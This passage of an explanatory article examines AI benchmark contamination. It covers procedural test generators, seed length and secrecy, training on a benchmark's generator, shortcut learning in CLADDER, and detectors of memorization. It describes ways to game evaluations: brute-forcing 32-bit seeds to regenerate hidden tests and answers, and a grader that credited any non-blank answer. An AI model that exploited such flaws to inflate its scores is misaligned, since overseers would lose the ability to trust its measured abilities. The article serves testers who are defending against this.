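Relabeling is another reason there are fewer distinct problems than texts. Swapping all the 1s and 2s in a Sudoku, or exchanging its first two rows, changes the text but not the puzzle. Such changes give 9! × 6⁸ × 2, or about 1.2 × 10¹², versions of a typical puzzle. (Srivastava and colleagues print the result as 10⁹.) There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed Sudoku grids, but only about 5.5 billion if relabeled versions count as the same grid. Each grid still yields a great many puzzles, depending on which cells the program empties.

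Relabeling stops a model from reusing a memorized solution unchanged. But a developer can relabel training puzzles just as easily, and a model that matches a relabeled puzzle to the original can translate the old answer. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (2026) explains that one existing Sudoku benchmark takes its items with up to 23 clues from a known collection, relabeling the puzzles and adding clues where needed. For items with 24 or more clues, the generator removes digits from random grids. A jump in difficulty between 23 and 24 clues could therefore come from the change of method.

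Logical formulas provide many more distinct problems. With ten variables and 30 different three-variable clauses, there are more than 10⁴⁵ satisfiable formulas, even when those that differ only by reordered clauses, renamed variables or swapped negations are counted as one. BeyondBench's conclusion is therefore sound for some of its tasks, though its general argument is not.

Counting possible outputs tells testers more than counting seeds. *MAADBench* (2026), a generated test of spotting anomalies in groups of AI agents, counts the versions of each puzzle by multiplying the choices that go into it: 1,319 math questions, the possible readings of an instrument, and the units by which a reading can change. This gives between about 500,000 and 340 million versions of one puzzle, and an item combines several puzzles. However, the math questions come from an existing dataset, so a model may have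 been trained on them even when the combination is new.

Another method is to generate a large sample and look for duplicates. *PuzzleClone* (2025) generated 86,000 puzzles and compared their logical structure, ignoring names and the order of interchangeable values. It found 83,657 distinct puzzles, so 2.7 percent were repeats. A tester can also use the number of duplicates to estimate how often a generator repeats itself. If a sample of 100,000 items contains five matching pairs, the generator repeats itself about as often as one that picks from a billion equally likely items.

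### A seed nobody can guess

Even a generator that can produce many different items gives no protection if a developer can find the seed. A seed of 32 bits (binary digits) has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so it allows at most that many different tests. Srivastava and colleagues report that one processor core can generate and check 10,000 items per second. At that speed, a developer can produce the first item for every possible seed in about five days.

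That is enough to break a test once the developer has seen one question, for instance in the logs of a company that runs the model. The developer searches for the seed that produces this question, then reruns the generator to get all the other questions and their answers. If several seeds produce the same first question, the second question will usually identify the right seed. Without a leaked question, the developer could generate every possible test in advance, which takes about five days on 1,000 cores if each test has 1,000 items.

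Each extra bit in the seed doubles the work of trying every seed. With a 64-bit seed, a million cores would need about 58 years just to list the first item from every possible seed. With 128 bits, there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, and even a billion cores would need about 10¹⁸ years. Longer seeds add almost no work for the tester.

However, the program must use all of those bits. The code behind a quantum-computing study, *Decision-aware validation of zero-noise extrapolation in QAOA optimization landscapes* (2026), computed 256-bit hashes but kept only 31 bits of each to start its random number generator. It produced 1,728,000 starting values this way under one set of conditions. About 695 pairs of them should match by chance if all 2³¹ possible values are equally likely, and the researchers found 693. The study wasn't about AI testing, but an evaluator's code could discard most of a long seed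 in the same way.

The seed also has to be random. If a program takes it from the clock in whole seconds, anyone who knows the day of the test has only 86,400 values to try. *GPTNT* (2026), which tests pairs of AI agents on a bomb-defusal video game, uses the numbers 1 to 50 as seeds. This makes the experiments easy to repeat, but anyone with the software can generate all 50 sets of bombs. Even a long random seed may not be enough if the program expands it with an ordinary random number generator, because some of these generators produce output that can be predicted from earlier output, as a later section explains.

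Even a long seed provides no secrecy once it is published. BeyondBench's code is public, and Srivastava and colleagues used seed 42 for all their evaluations, so anyone can reproduce the test and its answers. EnigmaForge's generator and seeds are also public. Eisner argues that nothing needs to stay secret because a new seed gives new items. That is true of future tests, but it doesn't protect the one already published.

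Publishing seeds lets others check the results. To also keep the problems secret until the test, a tester can draw a new seed for each round, give every model in that round the same problems, and release the seed afterwards. Models that arrive later need a new seed. Outsiders still have to trust that the tester didn't try several seeds and keep a convenient one, which is why some proposals draw the seed from a randomness beacon.

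### Tests from newly published documents

A tester can also make new questions from text that other people have recently written. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, a test built every six months from recent papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. A program turns passages into three kinds of multiple-choice question, in which the model has to put shuffled sentences back in order, choose the sentences missing from a passage, or pick the text that comes next. The researchers keep the questions private, use them for one round of testing, then publish them as expired.

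The ArxivRoll paper compares its method to the one-time pad, an encryption method that is unbreakable if the key is random, kept secret, at least as long as the message, and never reused. ArxivRoll shares only the rule against reuse. Its source papers are public before the test, so a developer can train on them, and a model with internet access can look up the original passage and copy the answer. A generator that creates problems from a secret seed at test time has no published source passage for a model to look up.

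This program also uses seeds to choose passages and wrong answers at random. Liang and colleagues made 32 versions of a test from the same papers and gave them to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Its scores had a standard deviation of less than one point. This shows that the random choices make little difference for a fixed set of papers, but papers from different half-years may still differ in difficulty.

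*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well a model predicts the text of new fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code, so it needs no questions. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. If a model assigns probability *p* to the actual next token, an ideal compression program guided by the model needs −log₂ *p* bits to store it. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The compression rate is the total number of bits needed divided by the original size in bits. A 1,000-byte text takes up 8,000 bits, so a model that needs 480 bits has a rate of 6 percent.

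A July 2026 test covered 80 models and 7,000 samples, 500 from each of 14 categories. Gemma-4-31B averaged 6.0 percent and the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B averaged 8.6 percent (lower is better). The method suits base models, which often follow instructions poorly. It needs the probability a model assigns to each token, so it doesn't work for commercial models that return only text.

New documents contain the variety of real writing, and no one has to design a generator that imitates it. But the tester can't produce a thousand more at a chosen difficulty, and a recent date doesn't guarantee new content. A news story may repeat an agency report, and a programmer may upload old code to a new project. Tan and colleagues remove near-duplicates within their collection, but they accept that recency alone doesn't show a test is uncontaminated.

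### Which abilities a program can test

Generation by program works when the program can both create a situation and decide whether the model handled it correctly. That covers arithmetic, logic, planning and many kinds of programming. It also covers some less obvious abilities. GPTNT tests cooperation, since the game's software determines whether the bomb is defused. EnigmaForge tests whether a model can work out what the problem is. When its prompts didn't state the question, the share of tasks that models solved ranged from under 4 to 80 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second of 25 models at recovering facts, but fourteenth at solving tasks without a stated question. (Some low scores in the study have another cause: content filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 items.)

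Srivastava and colleagues exclude commonsense, causal and creative reasoning from BeyondBench because these often lack a single correct answer. A formal theory can supply one for some causal questions. CLADDER, a generator released in 2023, uses such a theory to write yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question comes with a diagram of which things influence which and some probabilities. An example might be whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery. The diagram is needed to answer correctly because people who get the treatment may differ from those who don't.

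In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions to examine what a high score on CLADDER means. The program could produce only 74 different questions for backdoor adjustment, one of the ten question types. Many of the other questions had shortcuts. For questions about the average effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question used "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gave the right answer. For collider-bias questions, the wording determined the answer regardless of the numbers.

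To measure how well a model could score using such patterns, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were surface features such as the question's length, a few of its numbers, and whether certain phrases appeared. It scored 87 percent on questions it hadn't been trained on. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84 percent when answering directly and 94 percent when it could reason first.

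The researchers also deleted the diagram, the background conditions or both from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed the probabilities as well, a correct calculation was impossible, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, a separate test of causal reasoning with similar wording, leading models scored close to 50 percent, the level of random guessing.

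Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely seen CLADDER data in training and learned its patterns. There is strong evidence that a high score doesn't establish causal reasoning, but weaker evidence about what the models do instead. On one type of counterfactual question, the random forest scored 49 percent, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94 percent, so these surface features can't explain GPT-5.5's success there. The CounterBench result is also puzzling. The random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79 percent on CounterBench, so at least some of the patterns carry over to a test from another source, yet the leading models didn't benefit from them.

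A new seed can't remove such shortcuts, because the program builds them into every test it makes. Clarke and colleagues suggest making the generator so faithful to its subject that its only patterns are real ones, keeping both the generator and its output private, or always comparing models with a simple program trained on the same data. They doubt the first is achievable. The third takes little effort and would have shown that 87 percent on CLADDER is unremarkable.

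Even arithmetic problems are hard to grade when more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose a model sees the example 3 + 4 = 12 and must infer the rule. The plus sign might mean multiplication, or the rule might be to add 5 to every sum. Asked for 2 + 6, the model could reasonably answer 12 or 13, but the answer key contains only one of them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had another language model turn each written explanation into a short program. They counted an answer as correct if the program reproduced it and all the examples. In a manual check of 100 such programs, 96 matched the stated reasoning. Essays and research plans can't be checked this way, so a person or another model has to judge them.

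Language models can write questions on many more subjects, though without a proof that the answers are right. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance, and a second model checked them. The first model worked out the reasoning behind each answer before writing the question, much as the formula generator picks its assignment before its clauses. The questions were multiple choice so that no model was needed to judge the responses. Experts solved a random tenth of the questions and found wrong answers in 3 percent of those on machine learning and none of those on finance. Each check took about 24 minutes, so checking a fresh set of 1,000 questions would take about 400 hours.

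## Training on the problem generator

A new seed keeps a developer from training on the items in the next test, but the developer can still train on other items just like them. BeyondBench generates 10,000 items per second on one processor core, so a developer can produce a million practice items with answers in under two minutes.

Developers can train a model on a problem generator's output in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning uses problems paired with their correct answers and makes those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. A generator suits both methods because it comes with the answers and a grader.

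A developer may train on a test's problem generator without intending to cheat. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released more than 100 generators with graders in *REASONING GYM* and recommended them for both training and testing. Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) extended 94 of the tasks to 14 languages in *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, also for both purposes. A developer who trains on these collections to improve a model's general reasoning also prepares the model for any test that uses the same generators.

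### Atari agents that replayed their best game

Researchers building game-playing agents ran into a simpler version of the problem years ago. Many used the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets an AI agent play dozens of Atari 2600 games. The console had no source of randomness. Nearly every game started in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick moves always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorizing a good sequence and ignoring the screen.

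In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues describe a program called the Brute that does this. It records the sequences of moves it has tried and what happened after each, replays the best sequence so far, and occasionally makes a random move in case that leads to a better result. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

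The researchers' remedy was "sticky actions". At every step, there is a 25 percent chance that the game repeats the agent's previous move instead of carrying out the new one. An agent that watches the screen can adjust, but a memorized sequence soon stops matching what is happening in the game. If each of 100 planned moves differs from the one before it, the chance that all of them take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

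With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 on the game Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 on Space Invaders. DQN, a neural network that learns to choose moves from the screen, went from 3,501 to 3,123 on Asterix and from 673 to 687 on Space Invaders. At the time, researchers usually had the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start. Machado and colleagues found this less effective than sticky actions, because the game was still predictable after the wait and programs like the Brute continued to do well. The research software presented in *Dopamine* (2018) made sticky actions the default, but *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that many recent papers still relied on the random wait.

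Sticky actions stop an agent from replaying its best playthrough, but the agent can still practice one game for millions of steps and then be tested on the same game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) called sticky actions a superficial fix because agents keep encountering nearly identical situations.

### How many levels it takes to learn a game

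*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, introduced CoinRun, a game that generates each level from a seed. A character starts at the left of the screen and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The researchers trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, with a new seed every round. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played levels outside its training set. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. The table gives the percentage of these unfamiliar levels that the agents solved, for a simple three-layer network and a deeper one.

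| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both agents solved nearly all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, and it shrank faster for the deeper network. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 percent of them but 87 percent of new ones, and the gap didn't close until around 128,000 training mazes.

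The bottom row of the table shows an agent trained on the generator. It saw about two million different levels, and with 2³² possible seeds, only about five of the 10,000 test levels should have matched one of them. Its scores show no gap between old and new levels, yet no agent prepared more specifically for this test. Comparing scores on old and new levels reveals memorized levels, but it can't show whether an agent that has mastered every possible level of CoinRun can do anything else.

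The 2019 paper extended the approach to Procgen, a collection of 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the training levels. In one experiment, the researchers imitated the Atari setup by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. The agents seemed to make progress, becoming competent on the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

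Procgen has two sets of rules. The first measures generalization by training every agent on the same number of levels (500 by default) and testing it on new ones. The second measures how efficiently agents learn by having them train and play on unlimited levels for the same number of steps. Scores under the second set are comparable even though every agent trains on the generator, because they all get the same amount of practice. Public leaderboards for language models don't require equal practice, so a model trained on a million items from a benchmark's generator may be listed beside one trained on none.

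### What 66,000 practice items did on BeyondBench

Srivastava and colleagues tested how such practice affects scores on their own benchmark. They used seed 123 to generate 66,000 items, 22,000 for each of the easy, medium and hard suites. They trained each of five models on these items in two separate runs, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt at a problem with the model's other attempts at it. Each run went through the data 20 times. They then evaluated the trained models on the standard test, which uses seed 42. The hard-suite columns below are for supervised fine-tuning, and all figures are percentages.

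| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after fine-tuning | Overall, after GRPO | Hard suite, before | Hard suite, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.82 | 47.1 | 46.3 | 8.12 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.12 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 16.42 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.33 | 61.1 | 59.6 | 22.58 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.20 | 44.2 | 42.9 | 8.02 | 19.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.66 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 52.12 | 66.8 |

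Every model improved a lot. Qwen2.5-7B gained 21 points, which put it above the untrained Qwen2.5-72B (53.36 percent), a model ten times its size, and slightly above GPT-4o (57.17 percent). Its score rose from 61.62 to 89.2 percent on the easy suite and from 30.32 to 68.4 percent on the medium suite.

The true overall gains may be larger than those in the table. The overall score is supposed to be the average of the three suites, and the scores from before training match that average. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's three suites average 62.1 percent, but the table gives its overall score as 57.4. The other four models' overall scores after fine-tuning are also below their averages, by one to four points. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

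For comparison, Srivastava and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the test questions of two well-known math benchmarks. Its score rose from 83.2 to 99.1 percent on GSM8K and from 52.4 to 97.8 percent on MATH. Memorizing the questions recovered about 95 percent of the points the model had been missing, while practice on BeyondBench's generator recovered a third. They take this as evidence that BeyondBench resists deliberate manipulation. It does resist it better than a fixed test, but training on the generator still added 21 points, which is more than the model gained by memorizing GSM8K and would help a developer climb a leaderboard.

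They also argue that the hard suite has a ceiling of about 40 to 45 percent even after extensive training, because its problems are NP-complete. Their results contradict this. GPT-OSS-20B scored 52.12 percent before training and 66.8 percent after. The other four models finished between 18.8 and 34.2 percent, so no model finished in the 40 to 45 percent range. NP-completeness wouldn't create a ceiling anyway, because it concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, and these problems are small enough for the generator's own solver to finish.

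The slowing gains are better evidence of a limit. The first fifth of the data raised Qwen2.5-7B from 36.1 to 48.7 percent, and the last fifth added only 0.6 points. But one processor core can generate all 66,000 items in about seven seconds. They average 1,500 for each of the 44 kinds of task, fewer than the CoinRun agents needed for a single simple game. The experiment shows what a modest effort achieves, and a determined developer would use far more data, more varied data, or step-by-step solutions.

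Some of the improvement may be memorization. Srivastava and colleagues say that the different seeds guarantee no overlap between training and test items. But if the generator follows the paper's detailed procedures, thousands of hard training items would almost certainly include all nine possible N-Queens questions, with their answers.

The researchers also tried a mix in which 56 percent of the training items were hard, up from 33 percent. Qwen2.5-7B's gain on the hard suite rose from 12.2 to 14.8 points, while its gains on the easy and medium suites each fell by about nine points. The researchers conclude that skills don't transfer between difficulty levels. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the new mix also contained fewer easy and medium items. Still, the results are weak evidence that the models were learning particular tasks more than a general way of reasoning.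 Giving the trained models a different test would check this directly, but the paper reports no such results.

### Does the practice carry over?

Other researchers have made that check, with mixed results. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on one category of Reasoning Gym tasks and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8 to 52.9 percent and its geometry score from 0.8 to 23.2 percent. But training on algebra or games lowered its score by about two points on ARC, a category of visual pattern puzzles written as text.

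The largest gains probably reflect more than better reasoning. Training also rewarded the model for giving answers in the required format, and a grader can only credit an answer it can extract. Before this training, the model scored 48.5 percent on MATH but only 0.8 percent on geometry, which suggests that something besides weak mathematics lowered its geometry score.

Tests made by other people are more informative because the training didn't use their formats. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematical tasks, Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7 points on MATH and 0.5 on GSM8K. Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.1 and 0.5 points after the same kind of training, and gains that small could be due to chance.

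*Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) compared four collections of generated problems under equal conditions. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on ordinary text and instructions, and replaced a fifth of this material with problems from one collection at a time. Reasoning Gym raised the model's score on DROP, a reading test that involves numbers, from 33.1 to 39.2, but lowered its score on the algorithmic part of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 43.6 to 40.7. The researchers' own collection raised both scores, and the other two lowered both. Having many correct problems is therefore not enough to ensure that training helps, and some generated problems are not correct. The researchers found material defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks, including a grader that gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank. A model that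 practices with that grader can learn to write anything, and will still get full marks on a fresh test that uses the same code.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Its generator produces problems that test defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, it is reasonable to conclude that a bird can fly until one learns that it is a penguin. The 12 kinds of task include working out which claims survive a set of conflicting arguments and adding an argument that changes the outcome. The problems come in 15 levels of complexity.

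The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on fresh problems from 82 combinations of task and level, all from levels 1 to 12. They tested it on 1,440 separate problems, and its success rate rose from 20.4 to 53.3 percent. It also improved on problems unlike those it had practiced:

- On combinations of task and level from the same 12 levels that it had never trained on, success rose from 15.5 to 45.2 percent.
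- On levels 13 to 15, which are beyond anything in training, it rose from 6.2 to 38.4 percent.

Neither memorized items nor a trick that works at only one size can explain this. On a second, fixed set of 1,440 problems that Deveci and colleagues use to compare models, the trained model scored 52.7 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for the untrained Qwen3.5-27B and 45.0 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both had beaten the model before it was trained.

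The model's scores on 13 benchmarks other than ArgGYM changed little, with results ranging from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 5.4. Scores rose by 1.1 points on BoardgameQA and 1.4 on LogicNMR, two tests whose rules and exceptions resemble ArgGYM's. The model had started above 92 percent on both, so it had little room to improve. It didn't improve on DEFREASING or Belief-R, two other tests of defeasible reasoning, even though it had started at 70.0 and 49.9 percent.

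Even the largest gain, 5.4 points on a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, is partly misleading, because the model had also become less likely to run out of space before finishing an answer. On the questions where neither version ran out of space, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Deveci and colleagues acknowledge that these results come from one training run of one small model.

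Some studies report that training on puzzles also improves results on other tasks. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model trained only on logic puzzles solved 36 percent of a set of very hard math problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 16 percent before the training. This doesn't show how reliable a single answer became. In *PuzzleCraft* (2025), Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues used jigsaw puzzles made from photographs to train models that handle images. Three sizes of Qwen3-VL gained an average of 1.9 to 3.0 points on other image benchmarks. The researchers also warn that in this kind of training, puzzle scores can keep rising while the model's written reasoning increasingly fails to support its answers.

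Variety in the training tasks seems to matter. In *Gym-V* (2026), researchers trained models on one category of visual task and tested them on the others. Training on categories with varied tasks improved results on the other categories the most. Training on geometry helped the least and made some results worse, possibly because many geometry items mainly require reading one number off a picture.

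### Skill, practice or gaming

Srivastava and colleagues regard learning from similar problems as "genuine algorithmic learning", which is what they want BeyondBench to measure. There is a good case for this view, because the trained models solved problems they hadn't seen, except on the few tasks with hardly any distinct questions. ArgGYM's model also solved more complex problems.

The argument against training on the generator is that it makes scores less useful for comparing models. Leaderboard readers usually want to know how a model will do on problems outside the test. If a model hasn't prepared for a type of problem, its score gives some indication of how it handles unfamiliar problems in general. After training on the generator, its score mostly reflects that practice. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o both score 57 percent on BeyondBench, but readers shouldn't expect them to do equally well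 on a new kind of puzzle.

A high score on fresh items doesn't show that a model learned the intended method. The random forest described in the previous section scored 87 percent on CLADDER without learning anything about cause and effect.

Whether training on the generator is gaming depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If a company needs a model that solves ArgGYM's type of problem, the jump from 20 to 53 percent is a real improvement. If the score is supposed to measure defeasible reasoning in general, most of that jump should not count, since two of the independent tests of the same ability show no change. BeyondBench presents its benchmark as a test of reasoning, so the 21-point gain needs similar outside support before it can be counted as better reasoning. The evidence so far suggests that models learn something real from a generator, and that it extends to harder problems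 from the same program but much less to problems from elsewhere.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new seeds can't show whether it was trained on the problem generator. PARAMETR-Bench, a generated test in which models analyze simulated physics data, includes such a comparison. It published four seeds and their data so that web crawlers would pick them up, and kept a second set of seeds private. Four models took both versions in May 2026 to provide a baseline. If later models do better on the public seeds than on the private ones, they have probably memorized the published material. But the generator is also public, and a developer who trained on thousands of other seeds would raise both scores equally, so the comparison would not detect that training. It could also miss mild memorization, because each version has only 16 problems (four tasks with four seeds each).

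### A transfer test

Separating the two readings takes a second generator. Suppose a developer wants to show that practice on the formula program taught a model to reason about constraints. A fair test would go as follows:

1. Start with two copies of the same model. Train one on the formula program and the other on an equal amount of unrelated generated problems, with the same answer format and length limit.
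2. Test both copies on fresh formulas from the program, then on larger ones.
3. Test both on formulas from a second program that builds them differently.
4. Test both on the same kind of reasoning in another form, such as drawing up a work schedule in which certain people can't share a shift. Someone who hasn't seen the first program should write these problems.

The second copy is a control, because any training of this sort can teach a model to format its answers properly and finish on time, as in ArgGYM. Only the first copy's advantage over the second counts as an effect of practicing on formulas.

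The third step tests for shortcuts. A model trained on the original program's formulas may learn the counting trick described earlier, which picks each variable's more common form. A second program can remove the imbalance this trick relies on by also discarding clauses whose three literals are all true. A model that learned to count would lose most of its advantage on the new formulas, while one that learned to try values and back up after a contradiction would keep it.

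If the gain is general learning, much of the first copy's advantage should remain at the fourth step. If it is narrow practice, the advantage should be large at the second step and close to zero by the fourth. Results in between are likely, so reporting the size of the advantage at each step is more useful than a verdict. ArgGYM's results fit this pattern, with a gain of about 30 points on the untrained combinations and higher levels, and little or no gain on most outside tests. However, the study had no second copy for comparison.

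*Witness* (2026) comes close to the last step within a single collection of games. It trained two models on 22 games whose rules the player has to discover, then tested them on games with rules absent from training, including a private set. The models improved on the new rules, which is better evidence of general learning than improvement on any number of new seeds for the old games. However, the same team designed both sets of games, so they may share a style.

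Testers can also make narrow practice less rewarding by using generators that invent a new set of rules for each problem, as well as a new puzzle within those rules. According to an earlier paper on Sileo and colleagues' collection, also called *Reasoning Core* (2026), the collection's generators are deliberately this varied, so a model needs far more examples to learn them than to learn problems made from templates. This makes training on the generator harder, but still possible. Once a tester publishes a second generator to check for transfer, developers can train on that one too.

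## Detecting memorization

Some methods of detecting memorization search the training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so outsiders usually have to judge from a model's behavior whether it was trained on a test. Other methods need the probabilities a model assigns to a text, and a few need only its answers.

### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to look for long runs of words or characters that a test item shares with the training data. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. A match can be a false alarm if the test quotes a well-known passage, which may appear in the training data without the question.

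*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) measured how often reworded items get past these filters. Its term "soft contamination" refers to training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, or a more general problem that covers it. The researchers studied Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. They converted 260 gigabytes of that data into vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together, then had language models judge whether the closest matches to each test item were equivalent to it.

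Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in the training data, as did 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the equivalents. The search also found exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the Olmo team reports results. The team has since fixed this.

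The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP one. In a manual check, the first AI judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of unrelated pairs. With 100 or more candidates per problem, errors at that rate would give nearly every problem a false match, so the CodeForces result depends on a second model's review of the pairs the first accepted. For MBPP, about 40 percent of the sampled close matches were equivalents, far more than such errors could produce.

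### Testing the model itself

A published dataset lists its items in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may learn the order along with the items. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built a statistical test on this. It needs the log-probability of a text, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that exact sequence of tokens. The test has four steps:

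1. Divide the dataset into sections of consecutive items.
2. Compute the log-probability of each section in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within each section many times, and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the published order's log-probability, and use a t-test to check whether the differences are above zero on average.

If the order of the items carries no information, a model that hasn't seen the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. To see how sensitive the test is, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including ten test sets of roughly 1,000 items, each planted between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. The researchers then checked four public models and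 found little evidence of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that the test later flagged several multilingual test sets in the instruction-following versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

The tester can choose the rate of false alarms, so at a threshold of 1 percent, about one clean model in 100 will fail. The actual rate can exceed the chosen one if the published order is meaningful, for instance from easy to hard, because a model may assign such an order a higher probability without having been trained on it. A tester who generates the items can prevent this by shuffling them before publication. But the test can miss contamination if the items reached the training data one at a time, perhaps through forum posts, because the model was then never trained on the published order.

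Many commercial models return only text, which rules out methods based on probabilities. Deng and colleagues proposed in 2024 that testers instead hide one wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. A model can rarely deduce the exact wording of a wrong option, even if it can work out the right answer. Islam and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using options that were numbers, formulas or phrases of up to five words. All three models guessed far fewer options correctly in questions the researchers had newly generated than in three published benchmarks.

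The models still guessed some options in the new questions, which they couldn't have memorized. If the first three options are 10, 20 and 30, for example, a model may well guess 40. The published benchmarks could contain more predictable options like this, so the difference suggests memorization but doesn't measure how much occurred.

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, also needs token probabilities. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the observation that showing a model one item from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps it predict another, because the example reveals the dataset's style and format. If the model has already trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt its recall. For each item *x* in a dataset *D*, the tester computes

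Δ(*x*) = log *p*(*x* after another item from *D*) − log *p*(*x* alone),

where log *p* is the average log-probability per token of *x*. The contamination score is the share of the *N* items for which the example lowers the model's confidence:

*S*(*D*) = (1/*N*) Σ 1[Δ(*xᵢ*) < 0].

The bracketed term equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If an example lowers the model's confidence on 430 of 500 items, the score is 86 percent. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80 percent as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60 percent as no evidence. They also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. For models with known training data, a dataset used in training scored higher than an unseen one 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 90 percent for three older methods.

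However, a high score shows that a model is familiar with a type of data, not necessarily that it has seen the items themselves. After training on some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a model also got high scores on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. GPT-OSS-20B scored above 99 percent on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat and reasoning had made it bad at continuing plain text.

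Low scores can mislead too. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, ran CoDeC on GSM8K and got 1.3 percent for the older model Pythia-1.4B, 28.2 percent for Qwen3-4B and 78.1 percent for Falcon3-3B. When they redefined the arithmetic operations in each problem but left its story unchanged, the score fell to zero for every model. The models can't have forgotten the stories, so the score probably fell because the added definitions gave all the items a new format, which an example helps a model to predict. Zawalski and colleagues also report that formatting changes lower the score even for data a model has trained on.

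### How often the detectors are wrong

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models. LLM Dataset Inference compares the probabilities a model assigns to suspect items with those it assigns to similar items it is known not to have seen. When no such items exist, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has another model write substitutes. The three methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60 percent), counting inconclusive results as failures, compared with about 50 percent for a coin toss.

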